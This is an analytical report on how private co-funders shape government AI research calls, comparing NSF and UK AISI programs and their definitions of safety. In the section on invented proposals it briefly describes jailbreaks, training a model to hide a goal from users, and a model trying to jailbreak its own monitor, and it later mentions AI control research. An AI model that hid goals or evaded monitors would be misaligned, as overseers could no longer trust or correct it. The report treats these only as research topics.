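The calculation leaves out the cost of review and the foundation's influence over the content of the research. The public usually pays for review. Sandra Scholar, an NSF lawyer, told the 2015 workshop that a partnership that attracts many more proposals can be a problem, "because we're spending appropriated funds for someone else's review process". The foundation can also influence the research without moving any money between topics. Suppose the agency would have spent $15 million on the topic anyway, but the foundation persuades it to invite a different kind of project. The new wording then applies to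 all $20 million, though the foundation contributed only a quarter of it. This works only if the foundation gets involved before the agency has finished the call.

Matching offers also tempt an agency to put outside money ahead of scientific merit. David Eisenbud, who chaired the workshop's organizing committee, recalled that the NSF's strict rules on cost sharing in its grants were partly a reaction to "bargain-hunting". Researchers felt that the agency was sometimes choosing the highest bidder over the best science. A matching offer for a whole program creates the same temptation when the agency chooses between topics.

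### What studies of crowding out have found

Economists call it "crowding out" when one funder's money leads another to give less. Andreoni (2019) explains the simplest version in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* If people care only about their own consumption and how much a charity can spend, they will cut their gifts by a dollar for every tax dollar the charity receives. Andreoni adds that this prediction fails under more realistic assumptions.

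For a jointly funded program, the relevant question is whether private money affects public spending. Heutel (2012), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, tested for this effect and its reverse using data from nonprofits' tax returns. Government grants attracted private donations, especially to younger charities, perhaps because donors knew little about these charities and took the grant as a sign of quality. Private donations had no detectable effect on government grants. In an earlier version, Heutel reported estimates suggesting that private donations displaced some public money, but they were not statistically significant.

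Foreign aid for health is a closer parallel, because an outside funder gives to a government that already spends on the same thing. In *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure*, Dieleman and Hanlon (2013) used data from 119 countries over 16 years to estimate that governments cut their own health spending by $0.62 for each additional dollar of aid. The 90% confidence interval runs from $0.15 to $1.09, so the cuts could be small or could offset the aid entirely.

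At the central estimate, an agency that received $5 million with no matching condition would cut its own spending on the topic by $5 million × 0.62 = $3.1 million, leaving a net gain of $1.9 million. At the ends of the interval, the topic would gain $4.25 million or lose $0.45 million. The estimate concerns health ministries rather than science agencies, so these figures are not a forecast for AI safety programs. But they suggest that a co-funder shouldn't assume its gift will be additional just because the agency is enthusiastic about the topic.

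Dieleman and Hanlon also found that the effect was asymmetric, since they could detect no change in governments' own spending when aid fell by a dollar. The estimate is imprecise, but it gives a co-funder some reason to worry that an agency that cuts its budget when a gift arrives won't restore it when the gift ends.

### The year of talks before Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The foundations behind Safe Learning-Enabled Systems were partners before the call came out. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on LessWrong (a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers), says the NSF announced the program "after a year of negotiation", which puts the start of the talks in about early 2022.

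The post does not name the people or organizations that took part in the talks. Its author thanks Open Philanthropy for paying part of the cost and calls its support "essential to creating this opportunity", so the foundation is the most likely other party. Open Philanthropy's two-sentence description of the grant does not mention the talks. The NSF lists four program officers from three divisions as contacts in the call, but they may not have negotiated the program.

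The call is better evidence of the foundations' influence on the content than the year of talks. In it, the NSF wrote that the program "builds on the joint goals" of the agency and the two foundations. The phrase may be partly a courtesy to donors, but it is the agency's own statement that the foundations shared in the program's purpose, and it is consistent with their having been present before the text was final. A year of talks is not in itself evidence that the foundations fought over the content. BREAD took about two years from the first phone call, and much of that time went on paperwork.

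If Open Philanthropy's support was essential, the leverage may have been high. At most, $5 million in private money would have led the NSF to spend $15 million, or $3 per private dollar. This assumes that the planned $20 million included the foundations' money and that the NSF would otherwise have spent nothing on such research. However, the NSF could have funded some of the same projects through its ordinary computing programs, and a forum post expressing gratitude is weak evidence of what the agency would have done alone.

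Companies also discuss the scientific scope of a joint call before the NSF publishes it, according to UIDP, a membership organization for universities and companies that work together on research. Its president, Boccanfuso, traces one call, on sustainable polymers, to a workshop that UIDP convened in November 2022, partly to find topics for co-funded programs. Procter & Gamble, PepsiCo, BASF, Dow and IBM sent representatives to the workshop, and all five later helped pay for the call.

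Influencing a call at this stage doesn't always require money. *Action*, an online appeal to supporters of AI safety, urged them to coordinate their responses to an NSF request for input. It argued that the program managers who read such responses have great influence over the field, so even an unsuccessful bid to set the topic for 2023 might leave them better disposed toward AI safety. UIDP's *Unifying Efforts* (2024) similarly says that regular contact with program managers can help companies shape funding opportunities. A minority funder's money may therefore matter partly because it secures a year of conversations with the people who will write the call.

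### OpenAI's entry after the applications were in

OpenAI, by contrast, joined the Alignment Project late in the process. It announced its contribution on 19 February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). By then, the British institute had closed its call, drawn up its shortlist and put the full proposals through expert review.

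OpenAI's money came too late to change what researchers had been asked to propose. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the contribution as a way to fund more "already-vetted" projects in the current round and denies that the company influenced the selection. By that account, the money affected only how many good proposals the UK AI Security Institute could fund. OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for roughly 12 grants at the program's average of about £450,000 a project, and it was nearly half of the £12 million in new funding that the institute announced along with its new partners.

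A co-funder that joins late has one advantage, because it could look at a shortlist and offer money only for the projects it prefers. The foundations behind Safe Learning-Enabled Systems did not have that option when they negotiated. A co-funder could steer a program this way most easily in parallel funding. OpenAI's description of the deal rules this out, though neither the company nor the institute says in its announcement when their talks began or whether OpenAI saw the shortlist first.

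Anthropic, by contrast, was a partner from the launch, so it had a better opportunity than OpenAI to comment on the first call, whatever the size of its contribution. This does not mean that it did comment.

The role of Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that runs and advises philanthropic funds, is less clear. OpenAI writes that it is "supporting the grant's administration", and the institute lists it as a separate partner. Neither explains whether it holds OpenAI's money. If Renaissance passes a lump sum to the institute, the money is pooled in practice and Renaissance has little to decide. If it signs agreements with individual grantees, it could have some power over payments, and the arrangement would be closer to parallel funding. The contract between the three organizations would show which arrangement applies.

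OpenAI's late arrival limits its influence over only the first round. The institute planned to open applications for the second in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI would already have been a partner for several months. If the institute hopes for another contribution, it has a reason to listen to OpenAI when choosing topics, so the £5.6 million could affect the second call more than the first.

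## Defining AI safety in the call

A lead agency has to decide what counts as safety research before it can invite proposals. Researchers whose work falls outside the definition can't win a grant, and most of them won't apply. Their absence is hard to study afterwards because the agency has records only of the proposals it received. A co-funder that helps word the definition therefore influences who competes.

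The agency has no agreed definition of AI safety to adopt. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a paper on systems that act for their users, compares two well-known lists of safety problems. Amodei and colleagues (2016) concentrated on alignment and on robustness, which is a system's ability to cope with conditions unlike those of its training. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) also included monitoring AI systems for misuse and protecting the wider setting in which people use them. The American and British programs differ even more than these two lists do.

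### What each program counts as safety

In Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the NSF wanted evidence that a system would behave safely under stated conditions. A learning-enabled system is any system that includes machine learning, such as a car that uses a trained model to recognize pedestrians. The NSF told applicants to explain in plain English what safety means for the whole system and to list the assumptions about its surroundings that the safety claim depends on. Applicants also had to propose a way to measure how far the claim holds, and to check that method through simulation, prototypes and work with real systems. Unsafe behavior included crashes, wrong predictions and "silent failures", such as when a system reports high confidence in a situation it has never encountered or skillfully pursues an objective nobody intended.

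The agency excluded proposals that ignored safety, work that makes a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, and all research on securing systems against adversaries. It gave no reason for the last exclusion, but it may have wanted to avoid overlap with its own security program, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. In the Fairness in AI calls, it had already directed applicants with certain privacy projects to that program.

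The definition was flexible about the type of AI. The NSF gave medicine, criminal justice, finance and autonomous systems as examples, along with "foundational" systems that others might adapt for many uses. When it announced the first awards, the NSF said the program also covered generative AI.

In Fairness in AI, the NSF and Amazon defined the subject partly by its purpose. The NSF wrote in both the 2019 and 2021 calls that funded projects "will enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". Applicants could work on bias, transparency or accountability, among other things, but every project had to "show computational innovation". In 2019, the NSF expected the lead researcher to have expertise in computer science. By 2021 the NSF required it, so a sociologist or lawyer without that expertise could join a team but not lead one.

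The 2021 call did give such people more to do. The NSF acknowledged in the call that different statistical measures of fairness can lead to different conclusions, and that computer scientists can't choose among them alone. It wanted advice from policy makers, business leaders and the justice system, among others.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built the Alignment Project around two questions, set out in its *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that put "our collective security" at risk, even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions in the first place. Both questions concern danger from the AI system itself, rather than from a careless designer or a malicious user. AISI welcomes projects from any discipline that tackle either question, including those on problems it hasn't listed.

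AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a set of answers for applicants, defines systemic safety as protecting societies and their key infrastructure from the risks that come with using AI. It contrasts this with "model safety", which means making the models themselves less dangerous. The institute called the scope "deliberately broad" and mentioned the economy, education, the media, law and health. It asked for research on how such systems are vulnerable to frontier AI (the most advanced models) over the next two to five years, and on what might make them more resilient. It also wanted to find research groups it barely knew about.

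| Program | What a project must aim for | What falls outside | Main source of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | End-to-end safety, backed by rigorous evidence | Defense against adversaries; gains in ordinary performance | Failures in unfamiliar or extreme conditions |
| Fairness in AI | Fairer systems that more people will accept, through new computer science | Projects without computational innovation | Bias in data, algorithms and design |
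| Alignment Project | Systems that cannot carry out, or do not attempt, actions that endanger collective security | Risks that don't come from misaligned AI | The AI system's own behavior |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Social systems that can withstand frontier AI | Work only on making models safer | Weaknesses in society that the use of AI exposes |

The two British programs differed in both funders and subject. The institute ran the systemic grants, which focused on society, with two public research bodies and no private co-funder. The Alignment Project, which had AI companies among its partners, focused on models. This difference does not prove that the companies narrowed the project's scope. The institute already worked on model safety and presented the systemic grants as a way to add what that work left out, so it could have wanted one program of each kind whoever paid.

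### Four proposals under four definitions

A few invented proposals show how much depends on the wording.

- A jailbreak defense. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a chatbot into giving help that its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. The team would build a filter to catch such prompts.
- A verified drone controller. A trained model steers a drone, and the team would prove mathematically that the drone keeps a minimum distance from obstacles as long as the wind stays below a certain speed.
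- A bias audit. The team would test whether a company's face recognition product makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others.
- A study of deceptive models. The team would train a language model to hide a goal from its users, then look for signs of that goal in the model's internal calculations.

| Proposal | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Fairness in AI | Alignment Project | Systemic AI Safety Grants |
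|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak defense | No | No | Borderline | No |
| Verified drone controller | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Bias audit | Probably not | Only with a new method | No | Only if it concerns frontier AI in a social system |
| Study of deceptive models | Yes, with a tested detection method | No | Yes | No |

These verdicts are based on the published wording, and a program officer might be more generous. The drone controller is close to an ideal proposal for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems because it has a precise safety property, a stated assumption about the wind and a proof. But the team would still have to show that its method works beyond one drone, because the NSF asked for principles that "go beyond specific problem instances". To interest the AI Security Institute, the team would need a different project, one arguing that the same proofs could restrain a far more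 capable system that was trying to do harm.

The jailbreak defense does not clearly fit any of the four programs, though most people would call it AI safety. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems rules it out because a person who writes a jailbreak is an adversary. The Alignment Project is a closer fit, but it focuses on misaligned AI, and a chatbot that can be tricked may have no dangerous aims of its own. The team could rewrite the proposal around a model that tries to jailbreak a second model assigned to monitor it. The filter might be identical, but the threat would now come from an AI system, and the proposal would address the institute's first question.

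Research on deceptive models fits the subject of the NSF's call, because a model that hides a goal is a good example of a system "competently achieving unintended objectives". But a project that only documented the deception would fall short, because the NSF required techniques for establishing safety and a plan to validate them. If the researchers planted the hidden goal themselves, a strict reader might also classify it as a backdoor, a flaw that an attacker inserts during training, and apply the exclusion on adversaries.

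A bias audit by Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition product, was worse at identifying the gender of women and darker-skinned people than products from IBM and Microsoft, according to Government Technology's *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*. Amazon disputed their method and said that they had not tested its latest version. A similar audit would have fit the subject of the program that Amazon co-funded, and the NSF invited new statistical methods for detecting bias in working systems. But an audit that applied existing measures to a product might not have qualified, because it would lack computational innovation even if its findings were important. In 2021, the NSF funded projects with titles such as "Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Generic Image Representation", which suggest a remedy as well as a measurement.

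The requirement for new computer science protects companies from the simplest kind of outside scrutiny, but that is not evidence that Amazon asked for the requirement. The NSF funds basic research, and its computing directorate has good reason to require new computer science from any applicant, whether or not a company shares the funding.

### Tracing the wording of one call

A call's vocabulary can offer clues to who shaped its definition of AI safety. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call refers to "unknown unknowns", includes the phrase about unintended objectives, and requests methods of inspecting a model's "internal logic". All three passages have some counterpart in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which appeared in September 2021, 17 months before the call. Two less conspicuous passages match the paper more closely.

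| The NSF's call (2023) | Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities" and go into use in "high-stakes settings" | Machine learning systems are "rapidly increasing in size, are acquiring new capabilities" and go into wider use in "high-stakes settings" | Very strong: three claims in the same order, in the opening sentence of both |
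| Models "evaluated pointwise", which gives limited assurance through "static coverage" | Models "tested pointwise", which does little to assess "coverage" | Strong: an unusual word in the same argument |
| "competently achieving unintended objectives" | "competent errors", in which agents "execute wrong routines" | Moderate: a distinctive idea in different words |
| "inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models" | Tools to "inspect models" and find unexpected functions | Weak: many researchers were working on this |
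| "unknown unknowns" | "unknown unknowns" | Weak: a stock phrase |

The only identical phrase in the table, "unknown unknowns", is among the weakest evidence, because Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, made it famous in 2002 and engineers use it often. The opening sentence is stronger evidence. Two people who both chose to begin with the growth of AI systems would be unlikely to arrive independently at the same three points in the same order and in nearly the same words.

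Earlier NSF calls provide a check on these matches. The three passages do not appear in the 2019 and 2021 descriptions of the Fairness in AI program. But in 2019 the NSF was already encouraging research on "explaining the inference processes" of machine learning, so its interest in looking inside models did not begin with the foundations. The purpose later changed from understanding what affects fairness and trust to finding behavior that ordinary tests miss. Calls on closer subjects would make a better comparison, especially those on formal verification (proving that software meets its specification) and on cyber-physical systems such as aircraft and robots. Much of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call seems to come from these fields, including its discussion of semantics, synthesis and mathematical proof. If the NSF had already written about "unknown unknowns" in those earlier calls,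 the phrase would not be evidence of outside influence.

The foundations' documents add little. Open Philanthropy described its grant as support for "foundational research" on ways to "guarantee" the safety of machine learning systems, and both terms have close equivalents in the call. But the program already had a name when the foundation wrote this description, so it may have borrowed the language from the NSF. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, which covers a separate round of alignment grants, lists a category called "Truthful and honest AI". Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss honest models at some length. The NSF's definition does not mention honesty, so whoever wrote the call did not simply copy the foundation's preferred topics.

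Open Philanthropy also lists Dan Hendrycks, the paper's first author, among its 2020 fellows. It therefore knew his work, and one of its employees could have passed the paper to the NSF or suggested wording based on it. But the paper was public, and an NSF program officer preparing a call on machine learning safety would have had good reason to read it on their own.

The matches are good evidence that someone involved in the drafting knew the paper, or another text that shared its wording. They are poor evidence about who that person was. The weight of a match is a ratio:

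weight = chance of the match if one explanation is true ÷ chance of the match if the rival explanation is true

Suppose, using invented figures, that a writer who knew the paper would have a 30% chance of echoing its first sentence, and one who had never seen it would have a 0.1% chance. The match then favors a writer who knew the paper by 0.3 ÷ 0.001 = 300 to 1. But if an NSF employee and a foundation employee had both read it, the ratio between them is 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1, and the match doesn't help show which of them was the writer. Only a draft with comments or an email could settle that.

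The call's first sentence nearly summarizes the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, but the call is narrower in scope. Hendrycks and colleagues treat defense against adversaries as a main part of robustness and discuss backdoors at length, while the NSF excluded research on adversaries altogether. The NSF might have wanted this exclusion to avoid duplicating its security program, or the foundations might have wanted it to avoid a subject that already had many researchers. The call also leaves out most of what the paper says about teaching human values to machines.

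The same term can also have different meanings. Hendrycks and colleagues use "systemic safety" for using machine learning to address dangers in the environment around AI systems, such as cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute uses it for protecting society from AI. A computer search for the term would count this as a match between the paper and the British grants, though quite different projects would qualify under the two definitions.

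Sympathetic readers may also read their own ideas into a call. The NSF excluded work whose safety benefit comes mainly from better scores on standard measures. A project with a separate safety benefit could still qualify, even if it taught developers how to build more capable models. The LessWrong post that announced the program, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, instead claims that the NSF had excluded research with "high capabilities externalities", meaning safety work that also makes AI more powerful. One commenter disagreed, and the call's wording supports the commenter.

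### The 2019 dispute over Fairness in AI

Researchers had argued about a co-funder's influence on definitions four years earlier, when the NSF and Amazon announced their program. Nicholas Weber, who studied research funding at the University of Washington, told the Seattle Times that people who avoid company money might stay away from a federal program otherwise "uniquely tailored" to their work. In his view, a partner's name can narrow the field of applicants even if the definition does not.

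In VentureBeat's *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research*, Weber's remedy was for Amazon to "just give money to the National Science Foundation". Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures later did this for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but funders can still define AI safety together when the money goes through the agency.

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, raised that problem in *Nature* in May 2019. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), he wrote that companies' input is essential but that they cannot keep the power "to frame research on how their systems impact society". He wanted organizations that work on fair and beneficial AI to be publicly funded, peer reviewed and open to civil society. He also wanted governments to make companies share their data with independent researchers.

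AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* printed the NSF's emailed reply. The agency said that Amazon would not choose the projects and that the results would be open to everyone as publications, public datasets and open-source tools. Amazon's researchers could advise a team only if the team asked or agreed. The agency also wrote that partnerships bring "pressing, real-world" challenges to university researchers and help turn research into products.

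Most of this answers a charge that Benkler's argument does not depend on. A company with no vote on proposals can still influence the questions they address. The NSF came close to agreeing with him on that point, since bringing industry's challenges to universities is a way of framing research, but it thought this was a good thing. After naming the first grantees, the agency went further in *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, writing that "framing research questions in terms of real-world data and systems" would let companies apply the results quickly. Taken literally, this means that the companies do the framing, though the NSF may have meant the researchers.

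Amazon had made its own case before Benkler's article, when it announced the program. In *Amazon and NSF collaborate to accelerate fairness in AI research*, Natarajan, an Amazon vice president, argued that fair systems were critical to keeping customers' trust and that the company had to work with academics to keep biases out of the systems it built. Natarajan was open about this commercial motive, which is also the strongest reason to believe Amazon wanted useful results, because a business that loses customers over biased products has an interest in finding out how to fix them.

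His post contains several sentences that are almost the same as the NSF's call, including the one about "broadened acceptance". The match shows that both partners were content to describe the program to the public in these terms. It doesn't show whether Amazon or the NSF supplied the wording, because they published their versions at about the same time.

Critics have good reason to focus on that phrase. A researcher who asked whether the police should use face recognition at all might conclude that they shouldn't, and that finding would do little to broaden acceptance. Answering the question also takes little new computer science. A program can fund excellent research on making a product fairer and still leave out the people who think nobody should sell it. The Intercept (2019) went further, grouping the program with fairness initiatives from Microsoft, Facebook, Google and IBM and arguing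 that talk of "ethical AI" served the industry's interests.

The NSF could answer that acceptance has to be earned. Its call tied acceptance to the ability to assess and demonstrate that a system is fair, and a team that exposes bias contributes to that ability. By 2021, the NSF named face recognition, the technology for which outside researchers had criticized Amazon, as an area that needed new fairness research. The partnership evidently didn't keep a subject that was embarrassing for the company out of the call. The definition still favored repairing such systems over deciding whether to abandon them.

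Benkler and the NSF disagreed less about data than their exchange suggests. Benkler wanted researchers to have access to what companies know, and the NSF cited such access as a reason for the partnership. VentureBeat quoted a draft plan from the Computing Community Consortium, a body that promotes computing research, which warned that universities lacked the datasets, computing equipment and engineers that large companies had. But Benkler thought governments should demand access from companies, while the NSF offered them a partnership in exchange for it.

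Supporters of the program thought the critics were overlooking how little money the subject had received. Bill Howe, a colleague of Weber's at the University of Washington, called the program the first "expressly focused on fairness for AI" and "a long time coming". If an agency has no budget for a problem, a co-funder that defines the problem the same way can help create that budget. Researchers then have a reason to enter the field, and reviewers judge their work by criteria written for that field instead of comparing it with everything else in computer science.

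The same argument applies to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. A commenter on the LessWrong post cited an estimate that global spending on AI safety was $10 million to $50 million in 2020, and concluded that the program was worth about a year of global funding. This overstates the program's size, because the NSF spread its $20 million over two years. At $10 million a year, the program equals 20% to 100% of the 2020 estimate. Such estimates depend on what counts as safety, and a broader definition would make the program's share smaller.

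Benkler proposed more public money for independent research. When he wrote, the NSF had a budget of nearly $8.1 billion, and the proposed 2020 budget would have cut it by more than $1 billion, according to Government Technology. A fully public program on fairness would have been free of Amazon's influence but would have had to compete for money with everything else the agency wanted to protect.

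## Steering through priority lists, topic examples and earmarked tracks

The definition of AI safety in a call for proposals determines which projects are eligible, and the rest of the call influences which eligible projects researchers propose and which win funding. For example, a co-funder that wants more research on deceptive models could ask the lead agency to mention the subject as an example, put it on a priority list or set money aside for it. The agency would find it easy to add an example and hard to set money aside, roughly in line with how much each would increase research on the subject.

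### Five levers in a call

The steering methods below are ordered from weakest to strongest, assuming topics of similar breadth. A required section on a narrow subject can constrain researchers more than an earmarked track on a broad one, such as "AI in science".

| Lever | What applicants do | What reviewers reward |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative examples | Borrow an idea or ignore the list | Officially, nothing extra |
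| Priority list | Describe their work in the list's terms | Fit with the list, where they have room for a preference |
| Scored relevance criterion | Argue that their work fits | Fit, even at some cost in quality |
| Required proposal section | Plan a kind of work they might have left out | The quality of that work in every proposal |
| Earmarked track | Propose the topic or give up that money | The best proposal on the topic, however good the others are |

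Topic examples in a call for proposals don't bind applicants or reviewers. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), a call for research centers costing $16 million to $20 million each, listed eight uses of AI in astronomy, from cleaning up noisy images to building an "AI astronomer". It called the list "not prescriptive", so a reviewer who marked a proposal down for ignoring it would have contradicted the call. Applicants probably still treat such examples as hints, because the agency can hardly rule a topic out of scope after listing it.

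A priority list goes further because the agency states a preference. Researchers who already work on a listed topic have a reason to apply. Others need only a paragraph or two to redescribe their work so that it resembles a listed topic, so a list may change the wording of proposals more than the research.

Reviewers can enforce the preference once relevance has a score. Suppose they give each proposal up to 10 points for relevance and up to 10 for each of four other criteria. Project A gets 3 for relevance and 9 for everything else, for a total of 39. Project B gets 9 for relevance and 7 for everything else, for a total of 37. If the agency only adds up the points, A wins. If it also requires at least 5 points on every criterion, it rejects A despite the higher total.

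A required proposal section affects all applicants, even those whose topic already fits the call. In Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a team that only wanted to build a safer controller also had to plan how to validate it, and reviewers had to judge that plan. A co-funder that gets such a requirement into the call therefore changes part of every project in the program.

An earmarked track changes which proposals compete with each other. For example, a $20 million call might offer 20 grants of $1 million and draw 90 proposals on robustness and 10 on deceptive models. If all of them compete together, the average chance is 20%, and reviewers who prefer the robustness proposals could leave deceptive models with no grants. If the agency reserves $5 million for deceptive models, those 10 proposals compete for five grants and have a 50% chance, while the chance for the other 90 falls to about 17%.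 The agency can still refuse to fund weak work, but then it has to explain to the co-funder why the money is unspent.

### How the Alignment Project used its priority list

UK AISI combined a priority list with a relevance criterion. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* told applicants to choose the priority area that their proposal was mostly about. It also suggested that they use a problem statement of up to 500 words to explain why the problem mattered to the priorities. Relevance was the first of five criteria for judging these early applications, and applicants had to pass all five, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

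The relevance requirement allowed a wide range of projects, because a project only had to fit the objectives of the Alignment Project, whose two central questions are broad. The institute said it would "particularly welcome" projects that matched the listed priorities, but unlisted topics remained eligible.

But under a different criterion, actionability, the institute wanted results in line with the priorities. A researcher with an unlisted topic was therefore at some disadvantage, though it is hard to know how much. The institute gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so they could not find out whether their topic was why they were rejected.

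The short application window also favored people who already worked on the listed problems. The fund opened on 30 July 2025 and stopped taking first-stage applications on 10 September, so applicants had six weeks to find an idea, a team and a rough budget. Shortlisted applicants then had three to four weeks with a research sponsor from the institute, who could advise them on scope and objectives. So the lead agency could influence a project's content after the call had closed.

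Each partner could also steer the selection by scoring the full proposals against its own criteria. A co-funder's criteria could work as a second priority list, which applicants would not have seen unless the co-funder published it.

### Who wrote the list

Hilton (2025), in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, sets out 11 research areas and names the authors of each.

| Authors | Research areas |
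|---|---|
| Jacob Pfau and Benjamin Hilton | Probabilistic methods; evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning; benchmark design and evaluation; post-training and elicitation |
| Simon Marshall | Information theory and cryptography; computational complexity theory |
| David Africa and Edmund Lau | Learning theory |
| Cecilia Wood | Economic theory and game theory |
| Geoffrey Irving | Cognitive science |
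| Joseph Bloom | Interpretability |
| Julian Stastny, Tomek Korbak, "Mojmir", "Buck" and Alan Cooney | AI control |

The bylines don't list employers, but the institute published the agenda as its own work, and the overview refers to "our alignment and control teams". Irving was the institute's chief scientist, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Most of the others were probably on its staff too.

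At least one person from outside the Alignment Project's backers helped to write its priorities in his own specialty. *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) is the part on AI control, which covers ways to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. The "Buck" in its author list is evidently Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, which is known for its work on AI control and is not among the project's backers. UK AISI lists Shlegeris as one of the project's expert advisers.

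The Alignment Project says that it deliberately concentrates on areas that its authors think the AI safety community "currently underrates", so the institute was open about trying to change what the field works on. The overview also warns applicants not to read anything into the length of each part, because its authors wrote more about subjects that their own teams and collaborators had already studied, such as scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check) and especially debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge.

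These two statements are in tension. The wider field may still neglect an area that the institute's own teams have studied closely, but areas the institute itself has overlooked would get the least coverage. Despite the warning, researchers looking for well-specified problems will find more of them in the longer parts. The institute's research sponsors, who did the first quality review, presumably also knew the subjects of those parts best.

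### Did a paying partner change the text?

The best evidence on this point is an agenda that UK AISI published for its own alignment team about three months before the launch. The team planned to take promising approaches to alignment, find the gaps in the argument that each would make a system safe, and turn those gaps into problems for existing fields. It would then pay experts in those fields who weren't yet working on alignment. It wanted to hear from complexity theorists, game theorists and cognitive scientists, among others, and planned to begin with training honest systems through methods such as debate.

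The Alignment Project's list has an area for each of those three fields, and its authors acknowledge that it emphasizes debate. The institute evidently had much of the plan before it announced any partners, which makes it less likely that the co-funders steered the first round through the list.

Nothing in the bylines, the agenda or the guidance suggests that a paying co-funder drafted or changed any of the text, but co-funders may have commented informally. People who comment on a draft rarely get a byline, the authors don't name their "collaborators", and some partners may already have been talking to the institute when it published the earlier agenda.

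Anthropic could influence proposals indirectly. The institute invited applicants to look for ideas in other organizations' research lists, and gave those of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood as examples, so an applicant could end up proposing a project that Anthropic had suggested. But Google DeepMind and Redwood were not partners, so an organization evidently didn't have to help fund the program to be mentioned.

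A second priority list would be a better test, because OpenAI and Microsoft would have been partners while the UK AI Security Institute wrote it. But the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. If OpenAI gained any influence over the next call, it will therefore have to use it later or in a program with different terms.

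### Partner-funded themes in the AI Institutes

The NSF's 2023 call for AI institutes shows how co-funders can support separate topics within one program. The agency planned to spend $100 million on five institutes and divided the competition into three earmarked tracks, called themes.

| Theme | Partner | What the partner would pay | Planned institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Astronomical Sciences | Simons Foundation | Up to $20M, half the cost | Up to 2 |
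| AI for Discovery in Materials Research | Intel | Part of the cost; no amount given | 1 |
| Strengthening AI | Capital One | Part of one institute; no amount given | 2 or more |

The Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, was to provide $20 million of the call's $100 million, or 20%, assuming that the total included its money. Within the astronomy theme, it was to provide $20 million of $40 million, or half. It would pay in parallel, through its own award of up to $10 million to each astronomy institute. The call doesn't show who proposed astronomy, but the decision to have two of the five institutes in a national AI program study it is easier to explain if a partner had offered to pay half.

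The NSF wrote that Intel and Capital One would make "unrestricted donations", but the same sentence said the purpose was to fund institutes in the materials theme. The legal limits on restricted gifts may explain the wording. The sentence also conflicts with the NSF's description of the themes, which lists Capital One's contribution under Strengthening AI. This may only be a drafting error, but it shows that a company's claim to the theme it funds can be weak.

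None of the three themes was devoted to safety. Strengthening AI came closest, and every proposal for it had to pursue three goals. The first was "grounding", meaning that systems understand the concepts they use. The second was "instructibility", meaning that they change their behavior when ordinary users correct them. The third was alignment, which the NSF took to mean that a system's operation should match the facts, society's expectations and people's intentions. Applicants had to include a rigorous plan for evaluating alignment.

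The NSF thus combined an earmarked track with required content. Projects had to address alignment, but the broader aim of the research was to make AI more useful and more general. A team that only wanted to study deceptive models would have struggled to compete, because it also had to make progress on the other two goals. The agency also discouraged proposals that relied mainly on larger models and more data, unless applicants gave good reasons to expect a breakthrough. Nothing in the call suggests that Capital One asked for any of these terms, although the bank has an obvious interest in AI that works reliably.

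Strengthening AI also gave partners less direct influence. The Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had made no firm commitment, but they could decide during the review to support institutes that matched their priorities. The NSF let applicants attach a page explaining why their institute would interest a particular partner, which gave applicants a reason to write with that partner in mind.

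Applicants to this theme could also file a one-sentence statement that they would decline an award containing a named partner's money. This partly addresses Nicholas Weber's objection to Fairness in AI, because a researcher who objected to Capital One could still compete for an institute that the bank did not support.

### Do researchers follow the money?

All five levers depend on how researchers respond. The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how much funding it takes to make scientists change the direction of their research.

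The NIH lets most scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls. The calls Myers studied each set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as pediatric brain tumors. Myers measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that gives extra weight to rare terms that two texts share. Myers then used data on who applied to estimate how much more money a call must offer to attract scientists whose past work is further from its topic. The model also accounted for the expected number of rivals, since a crowded competition is worth less to each applicant.

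Whether scientists applied depended far more on how similar a call was to their work than on money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that scientists whose work was in the top 1% for similarity to a call were much more likely to apply than others, and that the effect was about 100 times larger than at the 80th percentile. Getting scientists to move one standard deviation away from their earlier work would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

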